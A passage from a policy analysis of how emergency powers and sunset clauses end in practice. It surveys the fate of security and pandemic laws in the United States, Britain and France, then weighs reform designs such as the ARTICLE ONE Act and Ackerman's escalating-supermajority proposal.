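Earlier presidents mostly used declarations to punish foreign governments, but several of Trump's have had large effects inside the United States, on energy permits, immigration and the price of imports. The August order is more traditional. It lets the energy secretary block dealings in grid equipment with foreign entities that he considers a security risk (Willrich 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency*).

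*One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) calls on Congress and the courts to rein in Trump, and recalls Justice Robert Jackson's warning in the 1952 steel case that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". The figures are consistent with his warning. A president who can use a declaration to get money or authority that Congress has refused has a reason to look for another emergency to declare. But most of the rise comes from one president, so it could reflect his view of the office rather than a general tendency, and a successor might return to the old rate.

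### The tariffs ended but the emergencies did not

Trump's tariffs are the clearest case of a court ending the use of an emergency power. In February 2025 he imposed tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, citing drugs and migration, and in April he declared the trade deficit an emergency and imposed tariffs on most of the world. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency but does not mention tariffs. No earlier president had used it to impose them.

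The government had a respectable argument that the 1977 law authorized tariffs. The law took its wording from the wartime trade act of 1917, and in 1975 an appeals court had upheld Nixon's 1971 surcharge on imports under the older act. Opponents, including an Illinois company that sells educational toys, answered that the power to regulate does not include the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court agreed with them, six to three.

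Trump complied the same day in an order published in the Federal Register as *Ending Certain Tariff Actions* (2026). He also announced a new 10 percent duty that day under a different power, a 1974 trade law that limits such duties to 150 days unless Congress extends them.

The emergencies themselves continued. The Court had ruled on what the 1977 law allows a president to do, so it did not need to decide whether a trade deficit is an emergency. Trump renewed the trade-deficit emergency on 24 March, a month after its tariffs ended. In July he also renewed the emergency over Brazil that he had declared in 2025 and used to impose tariffs, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Brazil* (2026) records. While an emergency is in effect, even without tariffs, the president can still freeze assets or block transactions without a new declaration.

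Congress had tried to go further than the Court. On 11 February, nine days before the ruling, the House passed *Relating to a national emergency by the President on February 1, 2025* (2026), a resolution to terminate the Canada emergency. The Senate had passed similar resolutions in 2025, but the Canada emergency was still on the Brennan Center's list in June.

The ruling also came about a year after the first tariffs took effect, and importers had been paying them in the meantime. That is fast for the Supreme Court but too slow for a control as brief as the one on Anthropic's models. A longer AI emergency could reach the justices, but they would most likely consider whether the statute permits the particular measure, as they did in the tariff case. If they struck down a ban on training runs, the emergency declaration could remain in force, and the president could try another measure under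 it.

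## How often security and pandemic laws with end dates end

A president can renew a declared national emergency alone, so the yearly deadline rarely ends one. A sunset clause in a statute makes a power harder to keep, because the legislature has to vote to renew it. Governments have put such clauses in many of their harshest security laws, often to win over skeptics quickly, but several of those laws are now decades old.

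### Sixteen sections of the PATRIOT Act

Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate and 357 to 66 in the House. To reassure members who thought it went too far, its drafters set 16 of its surveillance sections to expire at the end of 2005.

In March 2006, after two short extensions, Congress made 14 of the 16 permanent and gave the other two a new deadline. Section 206 allowed "roving" wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone. Section 215 let the FBI ask a secret court to order a business to hand over almost any record relevant to a terrorism investigation. A 2004 power to monitor a foreign "lone wolf" with no known link to a terrorist group had the same deadline. Congress extended all three powers four times between December 2009 and May 2011.

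Those votes involved little informed review. Many members voted for the 2011 extension without knowing that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using section 215 to collect the records of a large share of American phone calls. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the program in 2013. The three powers lapsed at the next deadline, on 1 June 2015, and a day later Congress restored them in the USA FREEDOM Act, which stopped the NSA from collecting the records in bulk.

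They lapsed again on 15 March 2020. The House had voted 278 to 136 to extend them, and in May the Senate passed its own version by 80 to 16. But President Trump, angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former campaign adviser, threatened a veto, and the two chambers never agreed on a final text. The FBI went back to a 1998 law that covers only a few kinds of business, such as car rental firms, though it may still use the lapsed powers in investigations that began before the deadline.

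By then the agencies had less to lose. The NSA had already shut down its replacement phone-records program, which cost about $100 million over four years and only twice gave the FBI information it did not already have. Fear of blame usually protects security powers, but it was weaker this time because the president was attacking the agencies.

Two of the 16 sections therefore ended, after more than 18 years. That is a low rate, but the Act's best-known powers without an end date are still in force. The FBI can issue national security letters, and the police can search a home and tell the owner later. The comparison is rough because Congress put end dates on some of the sections it trusted least.

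### A surveillance law that expired while the surveillance continued

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a court order for each target. The agencies also collect messages that Americans send to those foreigners, and the FBI can search for them without a warrant. Congress renewed the law in 2012, 2018 and 2024, by shrinking Senate majorities of 73–23, 65–34 and 60–34.

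In late April 2026, a short renewal moved the FISA surveillance program's deadline to 12 June. A procedural vote in the Senate then failed when seven Republicans joined the Democrats (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026), and six days later the House rejected a short extension (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). Part of the cause had little to do with surveillance. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, attributes the collapse in Democratic support to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a loyalist from the housing agencies, as temporary head of national intelligence.

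Section 702 of FISA expired on schedule, but collection under it continued. A special court approves the program for a year at a time and had done so on 17 March 2026. The Congressional Research Service explains in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) that any order issued before the deadline stays in force until it expires, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. Companies must still comply, and they remain protected from lawsuits. According to the Brennan Center, Yahoo tested a similar clause in 2008 by refusing an order because the law behind it had lapsed, and the court ruled against the company. The program had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

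Congress let the law lapse but may bring it back before the collection ends. In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore it. The senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees want to renew it before the new Congress meets in January. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports a plan to attach it to the annual defense bill, and argues that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the law. More than 25 civil society groups object that the plan would avoid a proper debate. In June, two Republican committee chairmen had asked the administration to identify what intelligence it would lose and, "if necessary", to draft an executive order to fill the gap, which Congress would not vote on.

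The deadlines have still changed how the government uses the power. FBI searches for Americans' messages fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The 2024 renewal wrote the FBI's internal rules for these searches into law, but it can't account for the whole drop, because the number had already halved by 2023. The approaching deadline gave the FBI a reason to tighten its rules early.

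### Britain's "temporary provisions"

On 21 November 1974 bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law. It banned the Irish Republican Army, let the police hold suspects for up to seven days with a minister's approval, and let the home secretary bar people from mainland Britain by "exclusion order". The Act was due to expire after six months.

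Parliament kept renewing Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974, and passed new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989. "Temporary Provisions" stayed in the title even after Lord Jellicoe, who reviewed the law for the government in 1983, recommended dropping the words. Roy Jenkins, the home secretary who had introduced the Act, wrote in his memoirs that he did not regret it but would have been horrified in 1974 to learn that it would last almost two decades.

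The annual renewal debates were short, and members could accept or reject the law but not amend it. Labour, in opposition, voted against renewal for more than a decade. Once in government, it replaced the temporary law with a permanent one, the Terrorism Act 2000, two years after the Good Friday Agreement had largely ended the conflict in Northern Ireland. The reason came from a 1996 review by the judge Lord Lloyd, which concluded that international terrorism would remain a danger even if Northern Ireland was at peace.

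This is strong evidence for the ratchet, though the government did give up some powers. In 1998 it let the exclusion orders lapse by leaving them out of the annual renewal. The permanent Act later let judges, rather than ministers, decide whether to extend a suspect's detention.

The September 2001 attacks started a new series of temporary measures. The first was the detention of foreign suspects without trial, which the Law Lords condemned in the Belmarsh case. In March 2005 Parliament replaced it with control orders, which also applied to British citizens and let ministers impose curfews, electronic tags and limits on whom a suspect could meet. Parliament had to renew the control-order power every year and did so until 2011, when a new government replaced it with a milder version, the Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures. Ministers lost the power to move suspects to another town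 but regained it in 2015. The new measures expire after five years unless renewed. Parliament renewed them in 2016 and 2021, and the current term runs to mid-December 2026.

Only 52 people were ever subject to control orders, so ministers had little to gain by ending them.

Another British power did end on its deadline. In 2006 Parliament raised the limit on holding terrorism suspects before charge from 14 days to 28, subject to yearly renewal. The government let the extra 14 days lapse in January 2011, and a 2012 law confirmed the 14-day limit. The longer period had gone unused for several years, so ministers could give it up without seeming to weaken the police.

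### France, 2015 to 2021

Terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris on 13 November 2015, and the government declared a state of emergency that night under a 1955 law passed during the Algerian war. The law let officials order house searches and confine people to their homes without a judge's approval. An emergency under the law lasts 12 days unless Parliament extends it. The National Assembly voted 551 to 6 for the first extension, which was for three months.

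France's parliament extended the state of emergency six times, the fourth time after a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice in July 2016. Police carried out more than 4,000 searches, many of them in the first few weeks. The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, two days after a new law put milder versions of its main powers into ordinary law. The new law requires a judge to approve searches in advance, and it lets officials confine a suspect to a town but not to a house. Officials can also close places of worship and set up security zones around events.

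The new law also had a sunset clause, set for the end of 2020. Parliament extended it to July 2021 and then made the powers permanent. Normalization therefore took two steps, although the French emergency is often cited as an instant case, and the second step got much less attention than the first. Judges gained some control along the way, but the people whom the police may now search or confine on suspicion that falls short of a crime would not consider the emergency over.

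### The Defense Production Act's many renewals

Congress modeled the Defense Production Act of 1950 on the war powers laws of the Second World War. At first it let the president direct military production, fix wages and prices, requisition property, settle labor disputes and control consumer credit. Four of its seven parts lapsed in 1953, the year the fighting in Korea stopped (Neenan and Nicastro 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*). Those parts, which included the price controls and credit limits, had affected ordinary Americans most.

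The other three parts are still in force. By 2023 Congress had reauthorized the Defense Production Act 53 times, often with short stopgaps. It also made a few provisions permanent, including the government's power to review foreign purchases of American companies, and widened the definition of "national defense" to cover natural disasters and terrorist attacks. Presidents have used the Act for vaccines, clean energy and, in 2023, reports on AI training. In October 2026 Trump announced up to $150 million under it for oil refineries (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) describes a wartime law that has become a general tool of economic intervention for presidents of both parties.

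Congress has sometimes treated a lapse in the Act as if it had never happened. The Act expired on 20 October 1990 and was not renewed until August 1991, after the Gulf War had begun and ended. Congress then backdated the renewal to the day of the lapse. Most of the Act expired again on 30 September 2025. *Defense Production Act Lapse*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, explains that this left contractors unsure how to treat government orders that are supposed to take priority over others. The 2025 lapse coincided with a government shutdown over unrelated matters. It ended in November, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

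The latest extension shows how little review a renewal can involve. The clause, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026". It sits in a stopgap spending law between provisions on overseas food aid and fees for chemical regulation. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* gives the votes as 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House. A member who thought the Act gave presidents too much power would have had to vote against funding the government in order to vote against the extension.

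A fuller review is under way in committee. The bill described in Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would extend the Act to September 2031. It would also let a president use the Act's strongest power, forcing companies to put government orders first, only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Presidents declare national emergencies easily, so this condition might not restrain them much. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill in April by 41 votes to 0, but in August it still had no companion in the Senate.

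### What legislators do with a deadline

Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams concluded in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (2012) that the clauses had done little to produce the serious review their supporters promise. One of the laws, passed in 2003 with a three-year limit, let the domestic intelligence agency question and detain people who were not suspected of any crime. A parliamentary committee reviewed it properly and recommended a new limit of about five years, but the government chose ten. The agency never used the detention power, which Parliament repealed in 2020 while widening the power to question.

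In *Sunset Clauses and Democratic Deliberation* (2010), John Finn was similarly skeptical of sunset clauses in counter-terrorism laws. He doubted that expiry dates lead legislators to deliberate more carefully, and thought they might make bad laws easier to pass. A member who has doubts about a bill can vote for it on the grounds that it is only temporary. If the law then becomes permanent, the sunset clause will have helped create a power that legislators might otherwise have rejected.

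Antonios Kouroutakis is more hopeful. *The Constitutional Value of Sunset Clauses* (2017) follows such clauses through several centuries of British lawmaking and argues that they can help a legislature keep control of the executive. From 1689, for example, the English army's system of discipline depended on the Mutiny Acts, which Parliament had to pass again roughly every year. The army remained, as everyone expected, but a king who wanted one had to keep calling Parliament. In *Snoozing Democracy* (2016), however, he and Sofia Ranchordás warned that legislatures in emergencies tend to postpone the deadline repeatedly.

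Both views fit the cases above. The deadlines seldom ended a power, but they gave opponents something to bargain with. Opponents won the most when new information had reached the public, as it had after Snowden's disclosures, and otherwise renewal was usually a formality.

The clearest vote against renewing such powers was in Canada. Its Anti-terrorism Act of 2001 let judges compel witnesses to testify in secret investigations and let the police arrest people to prevent an attack. Both powers had a five-year limit, and in February 2007 the House of Commons refused to extend them, by 159 votes to 124. The government held a minority of seats, and the opposition had turned against the powers, which the police had hardly used. Parliament brought both back in 2013, then repealed the power to compel testimony in 2019.

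### The pandemic powers that ended

The Covid-19 pandemic is the best recent evidence against the idea that emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law counted emergency declarations in 112 countries. More governments restricted more people at once than ever before, and critics on the left and right predicted that the restrictions would stay.

Britain's Coronavirus Act became law on 25 March 2020, less than a week after its introduction. Its temporary powers were limited to two years, and after pressure from backbenchers the government agreed to a Commons vote every six months. The first two votes passed by 330 to 24 and 484 to 76, and the third passed without a count. The first debate lasted 90 minutes. By the usual standard, these reviews were as cursory as those of terrorism laws. Yet ministers dropped some of the powers early, and most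 of the rest expired on schedule in March 2022.

The Coronavirus Act 2020 was less important than its name suggests, because ministers in England used a different law, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, to order people to stay at home. Those orders have ended, but the 1984 Act has no end date and remains in force.

The dates in other countries vary more than the outcome:

| Country and measure | Began | Ended | Length |
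|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Coronavirus Act | March 2020 | March 2022, for most powers | 24 months |
| South Africa, state of disaster | March 2020 | April 2022 | 25 months |
| Hungary, state of danger (with a break in 2020) | March 2020 | May 2022; a new one over Ukraine followed | 26 months |
| France, health emergency and the rules that followed it | March 2020 | July 2022 | 28 months |
| Thailand, emergency decree | March 2020 | September 2022 | 30 months |
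| United States, national emergency | March 2020 | April 2023 | 37 months |
| Philippines, public health emergency | March 2020 | July 2023 | 40 months |

Ten European states also told the Council of Europe that they were suspending some rights under the European Convention on Human Rights because of the virus. All ten suspensions had ended by 2023. By comparison, Britain's suspension over terrorism in Northern Ireland lasted from 1988 to 2001.

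France allows the closest comparison because it declared both a terrorism emergency and a health emergency within a few years. Parliament made the terrorism powers permanent and ended the health powers. In July 2022 ministers asked to keep the power to require a negative test or proof of vaccination at the border, and the National Assembly refused by 219 votes to 195. A compromise kept a test requirement for a few more months. The president had lost his majority in an election a month earlier, which made refusal easier. Most deputies also had constituents who had spent months under curfew, while hardly any had constituents whom the police had searched in 2015.

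This supports the explanations that rely on fear of blame and on who bears the burden. Health measures affected nearly every voter daily, and everyone could see deaths falling. Posner and Vermeule would add that the danger itself shrank, as vaccines and earlier infections made the virus less deadly, whereas terrorism continued. Because the political pressure and the shrinking danger coincided, their effects can't be separated using the pandemic alone. The pandemic does show that a large and frightening expansion of government power can end in most countries within about three years.

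### What governments kept

Some governments used the pandemic for other purposes before giving up their emergency powers. In Thailand, prosecutors charged more than 1,400 people under the emergency decree, many for joining anti-government protests, and the cases continued after the decree ended. Hungary's government ended its pandemic emergency only after amending the constitution to allow a new emergency over the war in Ukraine. Parliament was still renewing that emergency in 2025, which allowed the government to keep ruling by decree.

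Most pandemic surveillance tools were shut down or restricted sooner than critics feared, but some officials used them for other purposes. Singapore promised to use its contact-tracing app only to trace infections. In January 2021 a minister admitted that the police could get the data for criminal investigations and had done so in a murder case. Parliament then restricted police use to seven kinds of serious crime, and in 2023 the government shut the system down and deleted the data. Israel's domestic security service tracked the phones of infected people until the Supreme Court sharply limited the practice in March 2021. In 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou turned the health codes of more than 1,300 people red to stop them from protesting about frozen bank deposits. China abandoned most of the code system that December.

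Public health powers grew in some places and shrank in others. In 2022 Scotland gave its ministers permanent powers to impose restrictions in a future epidemic, much like those England already had. Britain also kept some harmless measures, such as wider use of video links in court. In the United States, many legislatures did the opposite of what the ratchet predicts. Kaiser Health News counted at least 26 states that had passed laws by September 2021 to weaken public health powers, so officials there now have less authority than they had in 2019.

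### Emergency rules across many countries

Case studies can't show whether some constitutions handle emergencies better than others. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have tried to find out by turning constitutional texts into data. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2018) builds an index from features such as who may declare an emergency, who must approve it and what extra powers the government gains. About nine in ten constitutions now have emergency rules. In related work, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that at least 137 countries were under a state of emergency at least once between 1985 and 2014.

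*Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) tested whether stronger emergency powers save lives in natural disasters. After allowing for how severe each disaster was, it found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. Disasters also did more harm to basic human rights where governments could easily declare an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most likely reason is that some governments use a disaster as a pretext to gain power and neglect the victims.

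That finding may partly reflect other differences between countries. A poor country with a weak civil service and a history of coups may both give its president sweeping powers and cope badly with earthquakes. The study can adjust for some of these differences but probably not all. It also measures deaths and misuse, not how long the powers lasted. Even so, it weakens the assumption that giving up checks on power at least makes people safer.

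Amanda Edgell and colleagues compared violations of democratic standards, such as arbitrary limits on the press, in 144 countries during the pandemic in 2020. They found no sign that countries with more violations had fewer deaths. Magnus Lundgren and colleagues found that, among 180 states, weak democracies with poor preparation for epidemics were considerably more likely to declare an emergency than either strong democracies or dictatorships, whose leaders may not need to declare one. In *The Bound Executive* (2021), which covers more than 100 countries, Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg found that courts, legislatures and regional governments had often limited what national leaders did, whereas Posner and Vermeule had expected executives to escape such limits in a crisis.

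### Counting the outcomes

The American, British and French laws described here can be sorted by the four ways a power can finish, with a separate entry for those that have not finished:

| Power | Enacted or declared | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PATRIOT Act, 14 surveillance sections | 2001 | Normalized in 2006 |
| PATRIOT Act, sections 206 and 215 | 2001 | Lapsed in 2020 |
| Section 702 surveillance | 2008 | Unfinished: law lapsed in June 2026, collection continues |
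| British Prevention of Terrorism Acts | 1974 | Normalized by the Terrorism Act 2000 |
| British detention without trial | 2001 | Replaced in 2005 |
| British control orders | 2005 | Replaced in 2011 |
| British 28-day detention before charge | 2006 | Lapsed in 2011 |
| French terrorism emergency | 2015 | Normalized in 2017 and 2021 |
| Defense Production Act, wage, price, credit and similar controls | 1950 | Lapsed in 1953 |
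| Defense Production Act, the remaining parts | 1950 | Unfinished: expires on 11 December unless renewed |
| British Coronavirus Act, main temporary powers | 2020 | Lapsed in 2022 |
| French health emergency | 2020 | Lapsed in 2022 |

Five of the 12 powers receded, three became ordinary law, governments replaced two, and two are unresolved. Only two of the eight counter-terrorism and surveillance powers receded. All five that receded lapsed, and no legislature voted to repeal any of them before its deadline. Congress did vote to end the American Covid-19 emergency, which is not among the 12.

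The totals depend on how the list divides up the laws. Counting each of the 16 PATRIOT Act sections separately would give 6 that receded out of 26. Counting Britain's exclusion orders separately would add another that receded.

A larger problem is that these laws are not a random sample. They are famous, and temporary security laws usually become famous by surviving. Scholars have written at length about Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Acts because they lasted 26 years, while few people remember that the American government once limited consumer credit under the Defense Production Act and then stopped. The list therefore probably understates how often such powers end. The pandemic cases may overstate it, since they all concern one danger that faded at about the same time everywhere. Calculating an unbiased rate would require a list of every law passed with an end date, including those that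 expired unnoticed.

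## Legal designs that make emergency powers end

Some emergency powers have ended on a set date without a vote to repeal them, but others, especially counterterrorism powers, have survived one deadline after another. Lawyers and legislators have tried or proposed several ways to make deadlines work better, or to do without them. Constitutions seldom help, because most specify in detail who may declare an emergency but contain much less on how it ends, according to Temple University's comparison of France, Israel and Germany.

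### Sunset clauses, with and without a required review

A sunset clause forces a vote, but it doesn't make anyone find out how officials have used the power. Some laws therefore also require an official body to report on that use.

When Congress renewed the PATRIOT Act in 2006, it ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to audit two FBI powers, including the power to issue national security letters. In March 2007 the inspector general reported that agents had misused the letters and that the FBI had underreported their number to Congress. This power had no end date, so Congress never had to vote on keeping it.

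The phone-records program under section 215 did face a deadline. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no threat to the United States against which the program had made a concrete difference. Congress ended the bulk collection at the next deadline, 17 months later. This is the best American example of a review and a deadline working together, though Snowden deserves much of the credit, because the board examined the program only after he revealed it.

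Canada's experience is less encouraging for reviews. Its Anti-terrorism Act of 2001 required Parliament to review the law, and in October 2006 a Commons subcommittee recommended keeping the secret hearings and preventive arrests for another five years. The Commons refused to extend them four months later. Nobody seems to have compared a large set of laws with and without required reviews, so the evidence is limited to a few cases like these.

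Another rule would let legislators endorse permanent changes only after democratic politics has returned to normal, as CIDOB (2024), a research institute in Barcelona, argues they should. France instead made emergency terrorism powers permanent in 2017, before that point. The rule would be hard to enforce unless it were in a constitution, since a legislature can usually repeal its own laws.

### Emergencies that end unless the legislature approves them

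Emergency regulations under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 expire unusually quickly by default. Ministers can use them to override almost any other law, but must put them before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both houses approve them. Parliament can also amend them, which it normally can't do with regulations. Even approved regulations expire 30 days after ministers make them, though ministers can then make new ones. Ministers may not use the regulations to ban strikes, impose military service or change the Human Rights Act.

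No government has ever used these powers. In March 2020 ministers ordered the lockdown in England under the 1984 public health law, which gave them 28 days to get Parliament's approval and did not let Parliament amend the regulations. They argued that they had seen the pandemic coming early enough to use other laws. Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, thought they preferred the 1984 law because it brought less scrutiny. Whatever the reason, the strict limits on the unused powers did not constrain ministers, because they could use a looser law instead.

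Spain's government can declare a "state of alarm" for 15 days, after which the lower house must approve any extension. In 2020 deputies approved the first extension by 321 votes to 0, the fourth by 178 to 75 and the sixth by 177 to 155. The government had to bargain with small parties for the later ones, and it let the emergency end on 21 June. But in October it declared another and asked for a six-month extension, which the deputies granted by 194 votes to 53. The Constitutional Court ruled that extension unconstitutional a year later, after it had expired.

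An executive can also get around a time limit by denying that it applies. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires an American president to withdraw forces from hostilities within about 60 days unless Congress authorizes them to stay. In 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya past that deadline, arguing that the operation did not amount to "hostilities".

The main U.S. reform bill, the House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), would end a national emergency declaration after 30 days unless Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. Congress would also have to approve each yearly renewal. An emergency can currently survive with the support of 34 senators, whereas the bill would require a majority in both houses.

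Several details deal with known ways around a deadline:

- Members could approve some of the powers on the president's list and strike out others.
- A committee could not bury the resolution, because it would lose control of it after ten days. Limits on debate would stop senators from blocking it with a filibuster, which normally takes 60 votes to overcome.
- The resolution could contain nothing except the approval, so Congress could not hide a renewal in a spending law.
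- A president who lost the vote could not declare another emergency over the same circumstances during that term.
- Existing emergencies would face the same vote when their next renewal came due.

The bill exempts emergencies that rely only on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Niskanen Center, a Washington research group that favors the reform, says this law raises special issues that need separate legislation. Presidents have used the law for nearly every emergency on the Brennan Center's list, so most of those emergencies would probably continue as before. The limits on investment in Chinese AI would probably continue too, if they still required an emergency declaration.

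Steve Cohen, a Democrat, and Chip Roy, a Republican, reintroduced the ARTICLE ONE Act on 20 August 2026 (Office of Congressman Steve Cohen, *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act*, 2026). The House sent it to three committees as H.R. 10132 (Congressional Record). The bill will die when this Congress ends in early January unless it becomes law first. Cohen had sponsored a similar bill, the *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), in June 2025. In 2024, committees in both chambers approved earlier reforms with only one vote against, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation. That October, the conservative group Americans for Prosperity signed a joint letter for reform with groups on the left, including the American Civil Liberties Union.

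The rule might end fewer emergencies than its supporters hope. *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* (Aftergood, 2019) describes an earlier version of the rule, under which the Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to approve most declarations. The declarations most likely to end would be those that a majority already opposes. The 2019 border emergency would have ended after 30 days, since both houses voted against it.

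### Ackerman's rising majorities

A simple majority is easy to find when the president's party controls Congress. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed requiring larger legislative majorities the longer an emergency lasts. The executive could act alone for a week, or two weeks if the legislature is not in session. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. After that, the government would need a 60 percent majority for the next two months, 70 percent for two more, and 80 percent for every later extension.

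If continuing an emergency requires the votes of 60 of 100 senators, any 41 can end it by withholding theirs. The general formula is the number of members minus the votes needed, plus one. The table applies this formula to the 435 members of the House and assumes that the percentages are of all members, not just those voting.

| Rule | Senators needed to continue | Senators who can end it | Representatives who can end it |
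|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 51 | 50 | 218 |
| 60 percent | 60 | 41 | 175 |
| 70 percent | 70 | 31 | 131 |
| 80 percent | 80 | 21 | 88 |
| Present law, against the president's wishes | None | 67, if 290 representatives agree | 290, if 67 senators agree |

The 50 in the top row applies only if the vice president does not break a tie. Under Ackerman's rule, either house could end the emergency alone. Six to eight months after an attack, 21 senators could end an emergency that would take 67 to end today.

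Ackerman expects the rule to change behavior well before the last stage. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the powers carefully. Legislators get some protection from blame because they can vote for the emergency at first and later say the situation has stabilized. He also thinks a governing party would find it harder to campaign as the country's savior if the emergency depended on its opponents' consent.

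A government that needs more votes for each renewal also has more reason to hide its mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency. The opposition would nominate three candidates for chair, and the governing side would choose one. The committees would have immediate access to all documents and report to the legislature before each vote. After the emergency ended, another opposition-led inquiry would publish its findings within a year.

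South Africa's 1996 constitution comes closest to this rule. A simple majority of the National Assembly can extend a state of emergency once, for up to three months, and every later extension needs 60 percent of all members. Ackerman welcomed the South African version but thought it too weak, because the African National Congress then held 266 of the 400 seats and could pass extensions alone.

By 2020 the party had only 230 seats, ten short of the 60 percent it would have needed. The government responded to Covid-19 by declaring a state of disaster instead of a state of emergency, under a 2002 statute that let a minister extend it month by month without a vote in parliament. It kept the state of disaster going for 25 months. A good reason for this choice was that a state of disaster leaves the whole bill of rights in force. But South Africa has never used the emergency powers in its 1996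 constitution, so nobody knows whether the 60 percent rule would end an emergency.

Supermajority rules may also be weak if they count only votes cast. In December 2016 the French National Assembly extended the terrorism emergency by 288 votes to 32, which was 90 percent of the votes for or against but only half of the 577 members. Even Ackerman's last stage would have allowed the extension if it counted votes cast, while his 60 percent stage would have blocked it if it counted all members. Counting all members seems better because legislators who are nervous about voting against a power can help end it by staying away.

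Ackerman thought Congress could adopt most of his plan as an ordinary statute, but Congress could then repeal it by ordinary vote in the middle of a panic. Vermeule makes this objection in *Self-Defeating Proposals* (2011), arguing that the politics Ackerman wants to restrain would also defeat his restraints. Tribe and Gudridge, in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), reject the project itself and criticize talk "of leaving the Constitution behind" in times of danger.

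The proposal is also poorly suited to existential risk. Ackerman designed it for terrorist attacks, which he thought could cause panic but did not threaten the existence of Western democracies. If a danger to humanity lasted thirty years, 21 senators could end a necessary control in the first year. His rule works best for harsh, short measures such as detention without trial.

### Separating the person who declares from the person who acts

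An official who gains power from an emergency is a poor judge of whether there is one. The Roman Republic addressed this problem with the dictatorship. In a crisis, the Senate could propose that the consuls, Rome's two chief executives, appoint a dictator. The consul who made the choice could not choose himself, so he had reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator served for at most six months, and nobody could renew the term. He had vast military and police powers but depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war.

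Ackerman counts about ninety Roman dictators in three centuries and reports that none overstayed his term. Some of them held office only to perform a ceremony, which makes the record less impressive. The regular office fell out of use after 202 BC, and the old time limit did not bind Sulla or Julius Caesar when they revived the title. *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* calls the Roman institution "widely cited but ill understood", and van den Berge, in *Roman Dictatorship*, disputes the common belief that strict law confined the dictator.

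Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004), in *The Law of the Exception*, trace the Roman idea into modern constitutions, where a parliament or another body often decides whether the executive gets emergency powers. They observe that established democracies now rarely use those provisions and that their legislatures instead pass ordinary statutes giving the executive temporary special powers. This keeps the legislature involved, but the powers can become part of permanent law, as they did in Britain and France.

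Article 16 of the French constitution lets the president both decide that there is a grave crisis and take whatever measures it requires. Charles de Gaulle used it in April 1961, when generals in Algiers tried to seize power. The revolt collapsed within days, but he kept the powers until the end of September.

*Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) examines how quickly countries recovered their earlier level of civil liberties after 850 emergencies. A fair share recovered very quickly, but countries whose constitutions give the executive more power in an emergency took longer. This is the broadest evidence that legal design affects how emergencies end, but it is a correlation, and countries that grant such powers may differ from others in many other ways.

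Requiring another body's approval does not always help. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) found that governments were more likely to break the constitution where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the emergency. Perhaps some leaders who expect the chamber to refuse act without asking it.

### Independent reviewers

Legislators often can't judge a security power because the evidence is secret. Since the 1980s Britain has appointed an outside lawyer or other senior figure to report each year on its terrorism laws. The current Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation can see classified material, and ministers must publish the reports by laying them before Parliament, except for passages that would harm security. If the reviewer concludes that a power is unnecessary, legislators have some protection from blame for voting to end it,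 because an expert who has seen the secret evidence agrees with them.

The reviewers have improved British powers more often than they have ended them. Lord Colville recommended abolishing exclusion orders in 1987, but ministers kept them for another 11 years. Reviewers can also support expanding powers, as David Anderson did in 2014 when he backed restoring ministers' power to move terrorism suspects to another town. Parliament restored it the next year.

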